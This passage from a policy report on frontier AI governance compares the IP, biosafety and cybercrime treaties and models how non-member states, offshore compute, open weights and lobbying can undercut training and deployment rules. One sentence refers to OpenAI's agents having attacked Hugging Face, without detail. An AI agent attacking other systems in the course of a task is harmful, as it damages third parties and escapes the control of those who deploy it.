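Attempts to go further with larger groups mostly failed. The United States, the EU, Japan and a few others negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), largely in secret, to set stricter enforcement rules outside WIPO and the WTO. Large street protests followed in Europe, and in July 2012 the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39. ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it.

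The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which twelve countries signed in 2016, had a strict intellectual property chapter that the United States had demanded. The United States withdrew in January 2017. The other eleven countries kept most of the agreement as the CPTPP but suspended 22 provisions, about half of them on intellectual property. These included longer patent terms to make up for official delays and several years of protection for test data on biologic medicines. The other governments had accepted these provisions to get better access to the American market, and suspended them when the United States withdrew. Governments that accept frontier AI rules only for market access could likewise drop them if they lose that access.

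### Genetically modified organisms

Companies first sold genetically modified (GM) crop varieties to American farmers in 1996, according to the Royal Institute of International Affairs' *The next trade war?* (2003). Governments that wanted international rules had two main forums. The WTO already had the SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health and requires import restrictions to rest on a risk assessment and sufficient scientific evidence. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 UN environmental treaty, required its parties to consider a protocol on the safe handling of GM organisms.

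Countries' choice of forum for biotechnology rules followed their commercial interests. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay, which exported farm goods and wanted open markets, negotiated together as the Miami Group. The United States and Canada also wanted the WTO to set up a working group on biotechnology. Most developing countries and the EU preferred the Convention on Biological Diversity, where importers could expect more freedom to restrict imports as a precaution. The convention also suited them because the United States had never ratified it, and so could lobby in the talks but not vote.

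Talks on the Cartagena Protocol broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 and concluded in Montreal in January 2000. The protocol requires an exporter to obtain the importing country's consent before the first shipment of a genetically modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed. The country must base its decision on a risk assessment, but it may refuse even where scientific certainty is lacking. Grain for food, animal feed or processing goes through a lighter procedure. Organisms meant for contained use, such as in a sealed laboratory, are exempt from the consent procedure.

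WTO law also lets governments act cautiously when evidence is insufficient, but only through provisional measures. They must then seek better evidence and review the measures within a reasonable time. A country could therefore refuse GM seed lawfully under the protocol and still lose a case at the WTO. The negotiators knew about this conflict but did not resolve it. According to the preamble, the protocol does not change the parties' rights under existing agreements, but this is not meant to subordinate the protocol to those agreements.

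The largest exporters did not join. Canada and Argentina signed but never ratified, and the United States could not join without first ratifying the parent convention. In May 2003, four months before the protocol took effect, all three complained to the WTO about the EU.

#### What the EC–Biotech panel decided

The complaints concerned a general halt to EU approvals of GM products, delays in approving particular products, and bans by individual member states, according to the WTO's *European Communities* (2006). The EU cited the Cartagena Protocol in its defence, especially its precautionary approach. The United States replied that it was not a party to the protocol, so the panel should not apply it, according to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*.

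The panel treated this as a question of interpretation. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires treaty interpreters to take into account relevant rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel held that the Cartagena Protocol was not applicable because none of the three complainants had joined it.

The panel also suggested a much stricter test. *WTO and MEAs* (2007), a commentary on a trade law blog, interprets the report as hinting heavily that "the parties" could mean all WTO members, not just those in the dispute. It suggests the panel may have been glad not to have to decide what would happen if everyone in a dispute belonged to the outside treaty. On the strict reading, very few treaties would count. Taiwan, for example, is a WTO member but cannot join most UN treaties.

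The EU lost the case but kept its approval system. The panel found that the EU had halted approvals from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. It also found against all the national bans because they were not based on proper risk assessments, according to the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006). Even a briefing by critics of GM crops, the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* (2006), concluded from the interim report that countries could still adopt strict biosafety laws and reject applications.

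Suppose sixty governments agreed a treaty on frontier AI without the United States, and Germany then barred an American model from its market because the developer had skipped the required assessment. If the United States complained to the WTO, Germany could not rely on the treaty as a defence. A panel could still use the treaty as evidence of what a disputed word ordinarily means, as the EC–Biotech panel accepted, but Germany would have to justify its refusal under WTO law. Its case would be much stronger if it had decided promptly and could produce its own written assessment of the model.

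If France, another member of the AI treaty, complained instead, the answer would be less certain, because the panel did not rule on that situation and its reports do not formally bind later panels. The sixty governments could reduce the risk by promising not to challenge one another at the WTO over measures the treaty requires. None of this would affect a training rule that Germany applied only to developers on its own territory, as long as it did not also keep out foreign models.

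#### Whether the rule spread

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety now has more than 170 parties, including Brazil, a major grower of GM crops. It spread without the United States because the parties were mostly importers, and joining gave them legal backing for a control on GM imports that they wanted anyway. Uncertainty about the WTO did not stop them from joining. UNCTAD's *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* points out that the panel heard the case while developing countries were still trying to reconcile their trade, food safety and environmental rules.

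Non-members kept growing GM maize and soya, but they could not ignore foreign buyers. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a GM wheat that was close to release, largely because farmers in the United States and Canada feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Importers had influenced a product decision in a country that never joined the protocol, but they did so through the threat of lost sales, which required no treaty.

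### Cybercrime

By the late 1990s, a hacker in one country could attack computers in another and leave the evidence in a third. Police needed similar criminal laws in all three countries and a quick way to ask each other for data. Governments could have asked the UN for a worldwide treaty or relied on older bilateral agreements. In 1997 the Council of Europe decided to negotiate its own cybercrime treaty, according to its *Milestones*. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa helped write it. The group could finish quickly because its members had fairly similar legal systems, and the treaty opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001.

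Parties to the Budapest Convention must criminalize acts including illegal access to computers, interference with data and computer fraud. They must also give police the power to preserve and seize electronic evidence, and run a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests from other parties.

#### How a regional treaty grew

In 2006 the United States became the first country outside the Council of Europe to join the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. According to the Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*, a government that wants to join first shows that its domestic law contains the required rules, or that a draft law is likely to introduce them. The existing parties then decide whether to invite it. Kiribati, for example, began work on a new law in December 2020, passed it in July 2022, received its invitation in June 2023 and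 joined in June 2024.

This procedure makes it harder to join without applying the rules, and gives governments a reason to change their laws first. The Council of Europe also trains police and prosecutors. According to its *Benefits of acceding*, more than 164 countries have used the convention as a guideline or model law, about twice as many as have joined. The figure comes from the organisation that promotes the treaty, and a country that borrows some definitions may still refuse to send evidence abroad.

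The convention had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Two more states had signed without ratifying. Overheid.nl's *Convention on Cybercrime*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Seychelles joined in September and Kazakhstan in October, which brings the total to 84.

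#### The rival at the United Nations

Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022 but never joined its Budapest Convention on cybercrime. It objected in particular to a clause that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if someone with the legal authority to disclose the data consents. China also stayed out, and India complained that it had taken no part in the drafting. Russia took its case to the UN General Assembly, which voted in 2019 to start work on a new treaty over the opposition of the United States and the EU. This is close to what Morse and Keohane call contested multilateralism, in which states use one multilateral institution to challenge the rules of another.

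Russia had more allies at the UN, but it got only part of the treaty it wanted there. It had asked for the treaty to cover offences such as extremism and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, but the convention covers hacking and fraud. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Meduza expected the Russian government to send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations.

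Many states that had defended the Budapest Convention then signed the rival UN treaty, and many governments evidently don't think they have to choose between the two. EU members had consistently opposed Russian attempts to replace the Budapest Convention, according to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded research project. But the EU, France and Britain signed the UN treaty in Hanoi, and Germany, Canada and the Netherlands followed in 2026. More than forty parties to the Budapest Convention have now signed the UN treaty, according to a comparison of the membership lists. Kazakhstan's parliament approved ratification of the UN treaty in November, Qazinform reports, weeks after the country joined the Budapest Convention.

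Ratification has been much slower. After the Hanoi ceremony, Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, thought the required 40 ratifications should not take long. By 4 December 2026, the convention had 96 signatories and three ratifications (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, and all three declined to be bound by the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice (Overheid.nl, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*).

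| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | November 2001 | October 2025 |
| Ratified or acceded | 84 | 3 |
| Signed but not ratified | 2 | 93 |
| In force | Since July 2004 | No; 40 ratifications needed |
| United States | Party | Has not signed |
| Russia and China | Outside | Signed, not ratified |

The ratification figures are hard to compare directly because the Budapest Convention has had 25 years to gather ratifications and the newer treaty only about thirteen months. The Budapest Convention took more than two and a half years to enter into force, even though it needed only five ratifications.

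#### Keeping the rules current

Some governments are already trying to expand the UN Cybercrime Convention. China has proposed a protocol that would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Russia wants offences for the criminal use of AI and a general clause covering other harmful acts committed with computers. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before any offence is added. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention's wording is technology-neutral, so it can already cover a crime committed with AI.

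These proposals concern people who misuse AI. They would not require developers to assess a model before training or release. China also wants rules under which companies that provide technical support, advertising or payment services could be held liable if they should have known that criminals were using those services. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol. The convention must have at least sixty parties before they can adopt one. In January 2026, governments failed to agree on the rules of procedure for the parties' future conference, mainly because they disagreed about how far outside groups may take part.

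The Budapest Convention's second protocol, on obtaining electronic evidence faster, opened for signature in May 2022. By June 2026, 52 states had signed it, but only four had ratified it, one fewer than it needs to take effect. The committee of the convention's parties has had more success with guidance notes, which explain how the 2001 text applies to newer methods of cybercrime and don't need ratification. It adopted one on botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in 2013 and one on ransomware in 2022.

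### What the cases have in common

| | Effect on trade | Were large producers inside? | Did non-members gain by staying out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS | Restricted trade in copies, but came with wider market access | Yes, and so were the main countries that copied | No; they would have lost the WTO's trade terms |
| Cartagena Protocol | Let importers restrict trade | Brazil was; the United States, Canada and Argentina were not | Yes at home, much less when selling to members |
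| Budapest Convention | Little direct effect | The United States was; Russia and China were not | Partly; they owed no help to foreign police but received less |

For cybercrime, "producers" is a loose term for the states with the most influence over the problem. American companies hold much of the world's electronic evidence, so membership in the treaty became far more useful once the United States joined. Some of the most damaging criminal groups work from Russia, which has often left them alone as long as they attack foreigners, and the treaty has not changed that even with 84 parties.

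All three agreements spread mainly because joining gave governments something they wanted. TRIPS gave them access to export markets, the Cartagena Protocol gave importing countries legal support for controls, and the Budapest Convention gave police faster help from abroad. But the number of members is a poor guide to an agreement's effect. The Cartagena Protocol has about twice as many parties as the Budapest Convention, but the American seed industry stayed outside it.

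Three cases can't establish a general law. All three ended in a treaty that took effect, so the sample leaves out most failed attempts, of which ACTA is one example. The conditions in the table also occurred together. TRIPS had large producers inside the forum, a package of trade benefits and strong American pressure all at once, and nobody can tell from one case which mattered most. TRIPS also came at an unusual moment, when governments were replacing the whole trade system and could make a single offer that few countries felt able to refuse.

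These cases are more useful for disproving general claims than for proving them. The Budapest Convention shows that a treaty can start in a regional body and spread to every continent. The Cartagena Protocol shows that most countries can join a treaty even if the leading producer of the technology it regulates does not. The UN cybercrime convention shows that a worldwide forum can adopt a treaty despite early opposition from the United States and the EU, although it is still unknown whether that treaty will work.

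### Where frontier AI differs

TRIPS took more than eight years from the start of talks to its entry into force, and the Cartagena Protocol and the Budapest Convention each took about seven. At the pace of revision that Heim and Koessler suggest, a computation threshold agreed at the start of such talks would be about three revisions out of date when the treaty took effect. Guidance notes would only partly solve this problem. They worked for cybercrime because the convention defines offences by what a person does, and breaking into a computer is the same act whatever software the hacker uses. A committee could interpret a duty to assess dangerous capabilities in the same way, but it could not raise a threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 through interpretation.

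Frontier AI also has far fewer producers than most of the activities in these cases. Dozens of countries had companies that copied medicines, and hackers can work almost anywhere. If the United States or China refused to join a treaty on frontier training, no other country could take its place. American companies and their government wanted TRIPS and could offer access to a large market in exchange. With a training rule, the United States would be the country to persuade, and it is hard to see what market access others could offer to change its mind.

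GM seed is the closest parallel, because a handful of companies developed most of it and their main home government stayed outside the treaty. The case is fairly encouraging for deployment rules, since importing countries gained control over what crossed their borders and exporters adjusted. It is less encouraging for training rules. The prospect of lost sales was enough to stop Monsanto's GM wheat, because the company had little use for a wheat that farmers would not plant. An AI developer shut out of foreign markets would earn less, but it would still have a reason to train a model, because it could use the model internally to write software and do research, including work on the next model.

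## How non-members can undercut training and deployment rules

A deployment rule binds every developer that wants to sell in a member's market, wherever it trained the model, but a training rule binds only developers under a member's jurisdiction, usually those with data centres or headquarters on its territory.

The harm can still cross borders. OpenAI's agents could have attacked Hugging Face from servers in any country. A member therefore stays exposed to accidents in non-members even if it strictly enforces a training rule. Enforcing a deployment rule gives it much of the benefit even if no other state joins, because the products on its market have passed the tests.

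The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches by applying its development duties to foreign companies, but only for models they offer in Europe.

### How many training runs have to move

A simple sum shows when developers' departures would cancel the benefit of a training rule. The figures are illustrative.

Suppose developers carry out 100 frontier training runs a year, 80 in member states and 20 in non-member states. Each run in a member state has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, and each run in a non-member state has a 2% chance. The expected number of incidents is 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.2 a year. The members then adopt a rule that cuts the risk of each run in their territory to 0.5%. If no developer moves runs to non-member states, the expected number falls to 80 × 0.005 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.8 a year.

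When a run moves to a non-member, its risk rises from 0.5% to 2%, which adds 0.015 expected incidents. The rule had cut expected incidents by 0.4, so once 27 of the 80 runs have moved (0.4 / 0.015 ≈ 26.7), the world is slightly worse off than it was without the rule. The leakage rate, the share of regulated activity that moves to non-members because of the rule, is then about a third.

More generally, let *p* be the risk from a run in a member before the rule, *r* the fraction by which the rule cuts that risk, and *q* the risk from a run that has moved to a non-member. The rule stops reducing total risk when the leakage rate reaches *rp* / (*q* − (1 − *r*)*p*), regardless of the number of runs.

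The answer depends heavily on *q*, which nobody has measured. A developer that moves may take its engineers and safety practices with it. If its run abroad has the same 1% risk as before the rule, each move adds only 0.005, and the rule does some good until all 80 runs have moved. But the developers most eager to leave may be the careless ones. If a run that moves has a 4% risk, 12 moves are enough to cancel the gain.

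Non-members can also cancel the 0.4 reduction even if no one relocates. If their own developers start more training runs because competitors have slowed down, each extra run adds 0.02, so 20 extra runs would cancel it.

### Moving the training abroad

Building a large data centre in a non-member is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Belfield (2024) estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. It would require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Belfield sees this as an argument for training rules, because regulators would have to watch only the five to ten largest companies. This advantage would shrink if better algorithms reduced the computation needed, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many smaller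 sites.

Renting is much quicker. The Chinese technology giants Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). They typically lease capacity from owners outside China. This offshore training increased steadily after April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

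This shows that companies can move frontier training within months if they have a strong enough reason. But they moved to get better chips, without which they could hardly compete. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US bans, trained in China. A duty to write a risk assessment is a much weaker reason to leave. The companies that left also couldn't move all their training, because China does not let them take private data out of the country. They still had to train models customised with a local client's data at home.

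The host country may know little about what happens in its data centres. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The United States had just begun requiring its permission for shipments of advanced chips to four Southeast Asian countries, and had announced curbs on remote access for Chinese companies.

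#### Where the computing capacity is

The research group Epoch AI uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The UN scientific panel's figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China match an earlier Epoch AI estimate based on counting clusters of chips. The two methods agree closely on the United States, but the figure for China is less certain, partly because customs data miss smuggled chips.

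If the United States joined a training rule, developers that wanted to leave would have to use the 28% of the world's capacity that is elsewhere. In the calculation above, the gain disappeared when a third of the members' runs had moved. A third of the American share is 24% of the world's capacity, almost as much as all other countries have together. Moving a third of the runs would take less than that, because training uses only part of this capacity. A company could free servers abroad for training by running its chatbots in the United States.

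The shares could also change quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, more than half of all capacity is less than a year old, so a few years of construction in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could make moving much easier.

If the United States stayed out, developers would hardly need to move, because most of the capacity would already be in a non-member.

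Members can discourage companies from moving training abroad by applying the rule to every company headquartered in their territory, wherever it trains its models. They can also require their cloud companies to report large jobs in foreign data centres, as Belfield suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so an American reporting rule would cover a good deal of capacity abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many customers rent access remotely, so a cluster's location does not determine who uses it. A rule based only on location would miss a company that stayed at home and trained its models on servers elsewhere.

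None of this helps a developer avoid a deployment rule. A model trained in Malaysia has to pass the same tests before sale in Canada as one trained in Texas.

### Catching up while members slow down

Countries that adopt a training rule may lose their technical lead to non-members, and may abandon the rule for that reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. It accepts that a halt by the leading country alone would most likely fail, because the second-place country would catch up and continue development.

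Leads in AI do not last long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the gap on a widely used mathematics test fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure as China.

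How much a rule slows developers depends on what it requires. Belfield thinks that a duty to assess risks before a frontier training run would add little work, because companies plan these runs long in advance and already check them internally. Each of the few frontier developers starts only one or two a year. Approval by a regulator could take longer. Abiri says that Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited about six months in 2023 for a security assessment that China requires before release. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks.

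A rule's effect also depends on whether it delays developers once or slows them permanently. Suppose members are three months ahead. A one-month wait before each model reduces that lead to two months, as long as developers can work on the next model in the meantime. A rule that made all their research 10% slower would eliminate the lead in two and a half years.

This assumes that developers in non-members progress independently of those in members. Some progress partly by copying, for instance through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 with scores close to those of the best American models on popular tests. Its hacking and mathematical skills were much weaker, which could be a sign of distillation, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.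 A developer that relies on copying would slow down too if the leaders did.

A deployment rule raises less concern about foreign developers catching up, because they face the same tests as domestic developers in the members' markets. A domestic developer could lose ground only in countries without the rule, and only if it had to hold back a product there as well.

### Serving models from abroad

Most people use frontier models over the internet, and the servers can be in any country. A provider with no offices, staff or assets in a member state can offer its model there through a website without doing the required tests, and the member state would find it hard to collect fines. The member state can block the website, but some users will get around the block.

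Avoiding a deployment rule by using a provider in a non-member country is easy for the provider and for individual users, but harder for companies. A bank or hospital wants a contract, support and someone to sue if things go wrong, and the member country can punish it for using an unapproved service. App stores and payment companies also have to obey local law. A deployment rule therefore covers most commercial use, but it can miss some private use, including use by criminals.

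Customers are more tempted to use an unapproved service when it is cheaper. A Jakarta researcher says in The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) that developers in Indonesia consider Anthropic's Claude the better model but "will always pick the cheapest one". A costly rule would push such customers towards providers that ignored it. But testing probably adds little to the price. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what a frontier model's developer spends on it, whereas prices already vary widely between models for other reasons.

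Remote services let developers in non-member countries earn money from customers in member countries, although they do not help anyone escape a training rule. If one of these developers saves money by skipping the assessment, it can undercut competitors that paid for one. MIRI would respond with import bans on such services, one of several trade measures that members could consider.

### Downloading open weights

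Open weights weaken a deployment rule more than a website does. Anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines, and the developer cannot take them back. The UK's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If a developer in a non-member gives its weights away, it may earn nothing in the members' markets, so members have little leverage over it.

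How much protection the members lose depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer or its partners. Studies measure this lag in different ways. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI uses its own general index. Mozilla measured the length of tasks a model can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the AI Security Institute measured only hacking ability.

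| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability on 3 December 2026, best Chinese model | 93 days |
| Raschka | The same, best American model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |
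| The Decoder, on the AI Security Institute | Hacking ability, July 2026 | 4–7 months |

These figures probably understate the lag somewhat. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which matter most for a training rule.

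On these estimates, a deployment rule that kept a dangerous closed model off the market would delay public access to similar abilities by three to ten months. That delay can still be useful, for example by giving software companies time to fix flaws first. But an open model can do damage without matching the frontier. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using published security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same approach failed against Chrome.

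Hardware limits who can run the largest models. The weights of Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more specialised chips for running it. On the index Mozilla used, the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Most users of the largest open models therefore rent them from a hosting company. A member can require hosts on its territory to offer only tested models, but it has much less control over small models that people run themselves.

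Open weights can also undercut training rules, because a developer in a non-member country can improve a published model instead of training one from scratch. This costs far less than a complete training run and may stay below a computation threshold.

#### How widely companies use Chinese models

Developers in China already meet much of the demand for open models, and China would probably not join a treaty written by Western governments. The Wire China reported in June 2026 that the American share of downloads from platforms such as Hugging Face had fallen from 60% to 16% in four years. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China.

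Some American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model" because it was fast, cheap and good enough, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Other organisations could not use Chinese models because of branding or compliance concerns.

Both counts overstate Chinese developers' market share. A download may never lead to any use, and OpenRouter serves software developers who shop around for low prices. Even there, closed models accounted for 96% of revenue between May and September 2025. Customers still pay for the best models, so a developer that had to leave a large market would lose substantial income.

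The Airbnb case also suggests that a deployment rule should bind companies that build a model into their products, as well as the model's developer. Under a rule that applied only to developers, the United States would have to pursue Alibaba, whereas the broader rule would also bind Airbnb, which has its headquarters in San Francisco. The organisations that avoid Chinese models for compliance reasons show that established companies respond to such duties.

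### Emigration and lobbying

Few people can advance frontier AI, so MIRI fears that even a handful moving to a non-member could help it a great deal. Contracts can stop them from taking documents but not from taking what they know. Abiri notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China, so many have already moved countries once and have ties elsewhere.

Moving abroad is still personally difficult, and researchers can do little frontier work without large numbers of chips, most of which are in the United States. A duty to assess risks would also fall on employers, so it would give few researchers a reason to leave. A ban on their field would give them a stronger reason. MIRI's proposal therefore includes duties that apply to people even when they are abroad, so a researcher from a member state who did banned work in a non-member state could face arrest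 at home. Emigration could slowly weaken a training rule but would hardly weaken a deployment rule, because emigrants would still have to meet a member state's conditions to sell a model there.

Lobbying can defeat both training and deployment rules, and it costs a company little because the company only has to persuade a government that it might move. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI still sells its models in Europe. A government that had weakened its rule in those few days would have done so in response to a threat that the company did not carry out.

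In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years, partly because of global competition. Lobbying contributed to the later postponement of the high-risk rules, as did delays in the technical standards that companies needed.

MIRI expects such pressure to spread. Companies in a state considering membership would point to competitors in non-member states and ask their own government to stay out too. Each government that agreed to stay out would give companies in the next state a stronger argument.

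### Whether rules drive developers away

Developers have told several governments that strict rules will send AI work elsewhere. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "regulatory arbitrage", in which developers choose the countries with the least oversight. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that companies decide where to train based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Tech Nation, a British industry group, reported that 43% of the founders it surveyed were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders who consider moving may not do so, however, and Tech Nation also mentioned a shortage of investment and skilled staff.

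Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and argues that it rests on false assumptions. Competitors catch up within months, so a country that drops its rules gains only a brief advantage. Well-designed rules also cost little and may speed companies up. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and fixed procedures. Financial companies that tested products under supervision in a British scheme got approval 40% faster than usual. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weak technology sector mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

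The evidence is mostly indirect. Drug reviews got faster because the regulator had deadlines and more money, which does not show that the reviews cost companies little. The companies in the British scheme had applied and been good enough to get in, so they might have done well anyway. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that a light and predictable duty is unlikely to drive many developers away.

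If leads are short, as Abiri argues, and competitors reach the same abilities within months, a country gains little by abandoning its training rule. But the rule also protects the world for only those months unless the competitors' governments adopt one too. Some of these governments may already have their own rules, such as China's security assessments, so a country outside a treaty may still have oversight.

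#### The Brussels Effect

In a 2012 article and a later book, Bradford also described companies that, instead of leaving, apply EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires them to. Bradford called this the "Brussels Effect". It tends to happen when the market is large, the regulator can enforce its rules, the rules are strict, the people or things they cover cannot easily move away, and companies find it impractical to make different products for different markets.

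Frontier AI meets the last two conditions only in part. A developer cannot escape a deployment rule by moving its offices, because European customers stay in Europe, but it can move training. It can also easily switch off a feature for European users, but it usually trains one model for the whole world. If sale in Europe depends on an assessment made before training, the developer cannot assess only the European copy. A training duty tied to market access may therefore spread further than a rule about features, as long as the developer wants the European market enough to comply.

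The responses to EU rules so far include all three options open to a developer:

- **Comply.** Most of the large developers signed the EU's code of practice, though xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.
- **Delay.** Google opened its Bard chatbot to EU users in July 2023, about four months after its first release in the United States and Britain.
- **Withhold.** In 2024 Meta refused to license some of its Llama models that process images to people and companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use products that others had built with them.

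Google's delay and Meta's refusal are weak evidence about the AI Act. Google waited because of questions from the Irish data protection authority, before the Act existed, and Meta's complaint in 2024 was also mainly about data protection law. But both cases show that developers will keep a product out of a market of some 450 million people for months or longer when the rules are unclear. A smaller market would have less influence over developers, which is one reason the number and size of a rule's members matter.

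### Lessons from carbon leakage

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy for decades. If Europe makes steelmakers pay for their emissions, production may shift to countries that do not charge for them. The carbon leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the reduction at home, so at 100% the policy does not reduce global emissions.

Branger and Quirion (2014) reviewed 25 modelling studies, which predicted an average leakage rate of 14% when governments did not charge for the carbon in imports and 6% when they did. Studies of the observed effects of the EU's emissions trading system have found less leakage. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) followed the emissions of multinational companies, which could shift production between their own plants, and found no evidence that they had moved emissions out of Europe. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) did find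 an effect for the Kyoto Protocol. Countries with binding targets imported about 8% more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without them.

The carbon measure differs from the share of training runs that move, but it can be applied to the illustrative calculation. A rate of 14% corresponds to about three of the 80 runs moving. Expected incidents would then be about 0.84 a year instead of 0.8, so the rule would keep nearly all its benefit. If 27 runs moved, the rate would be about 100%.

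There are good reasons to doubt that leakage would be as minor a problem for training as for steel. The EU gave its most exposed industries most of their emission permits for free, so the studies measured leakage under a policy designed to prevent it. A developer can also rent computing capacity abroad within months, whereas a steel plant stays where it is for decades. Finally, the carbon estimates are averages over thousands of factories, but a handful of companies carry out most frontier training, so two or three decisions could account for all 27 runs.

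## How many members a rule needs

A state that would welcome a strict training rule may still prefer to stay out while others join. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), countries benefit when other nations restrict dangerous AI but would like to keep their own lead in development. Economists call this free riding and have a standard model of how far it limits a treaty's membership.

### Barrett's model

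In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) assumes that states are identical and that nobody can force them to join a treaty. Each state first decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to take a costly precaution, based on what is best for them as a group, while each non-member decides for itself.

Suppose there are ten states, and the precaution is a strict control on training runs. Each state that takes it loses 3.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state acting alone would lose a net 2.5, so none does. If *k* states act together, each nets *k* − 3.5, which is positive only when *k* is at least four.

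| Members | Each member nets | Each non-member gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, because acting would cost them 0.5 each | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (none left) |

Only an agreement with four members is stable. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose by continuing to take the precaution, so they stop. The state that left then gets nothing instead of the 0.5 it had as a member, so it has a reason to stay. A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining but gets 4 by staying out, because taking the precaution itself would lower its payoff by 3.5 and add only 1 to its benefits. So six states stay out, although all ten would be better off if everyone joined.

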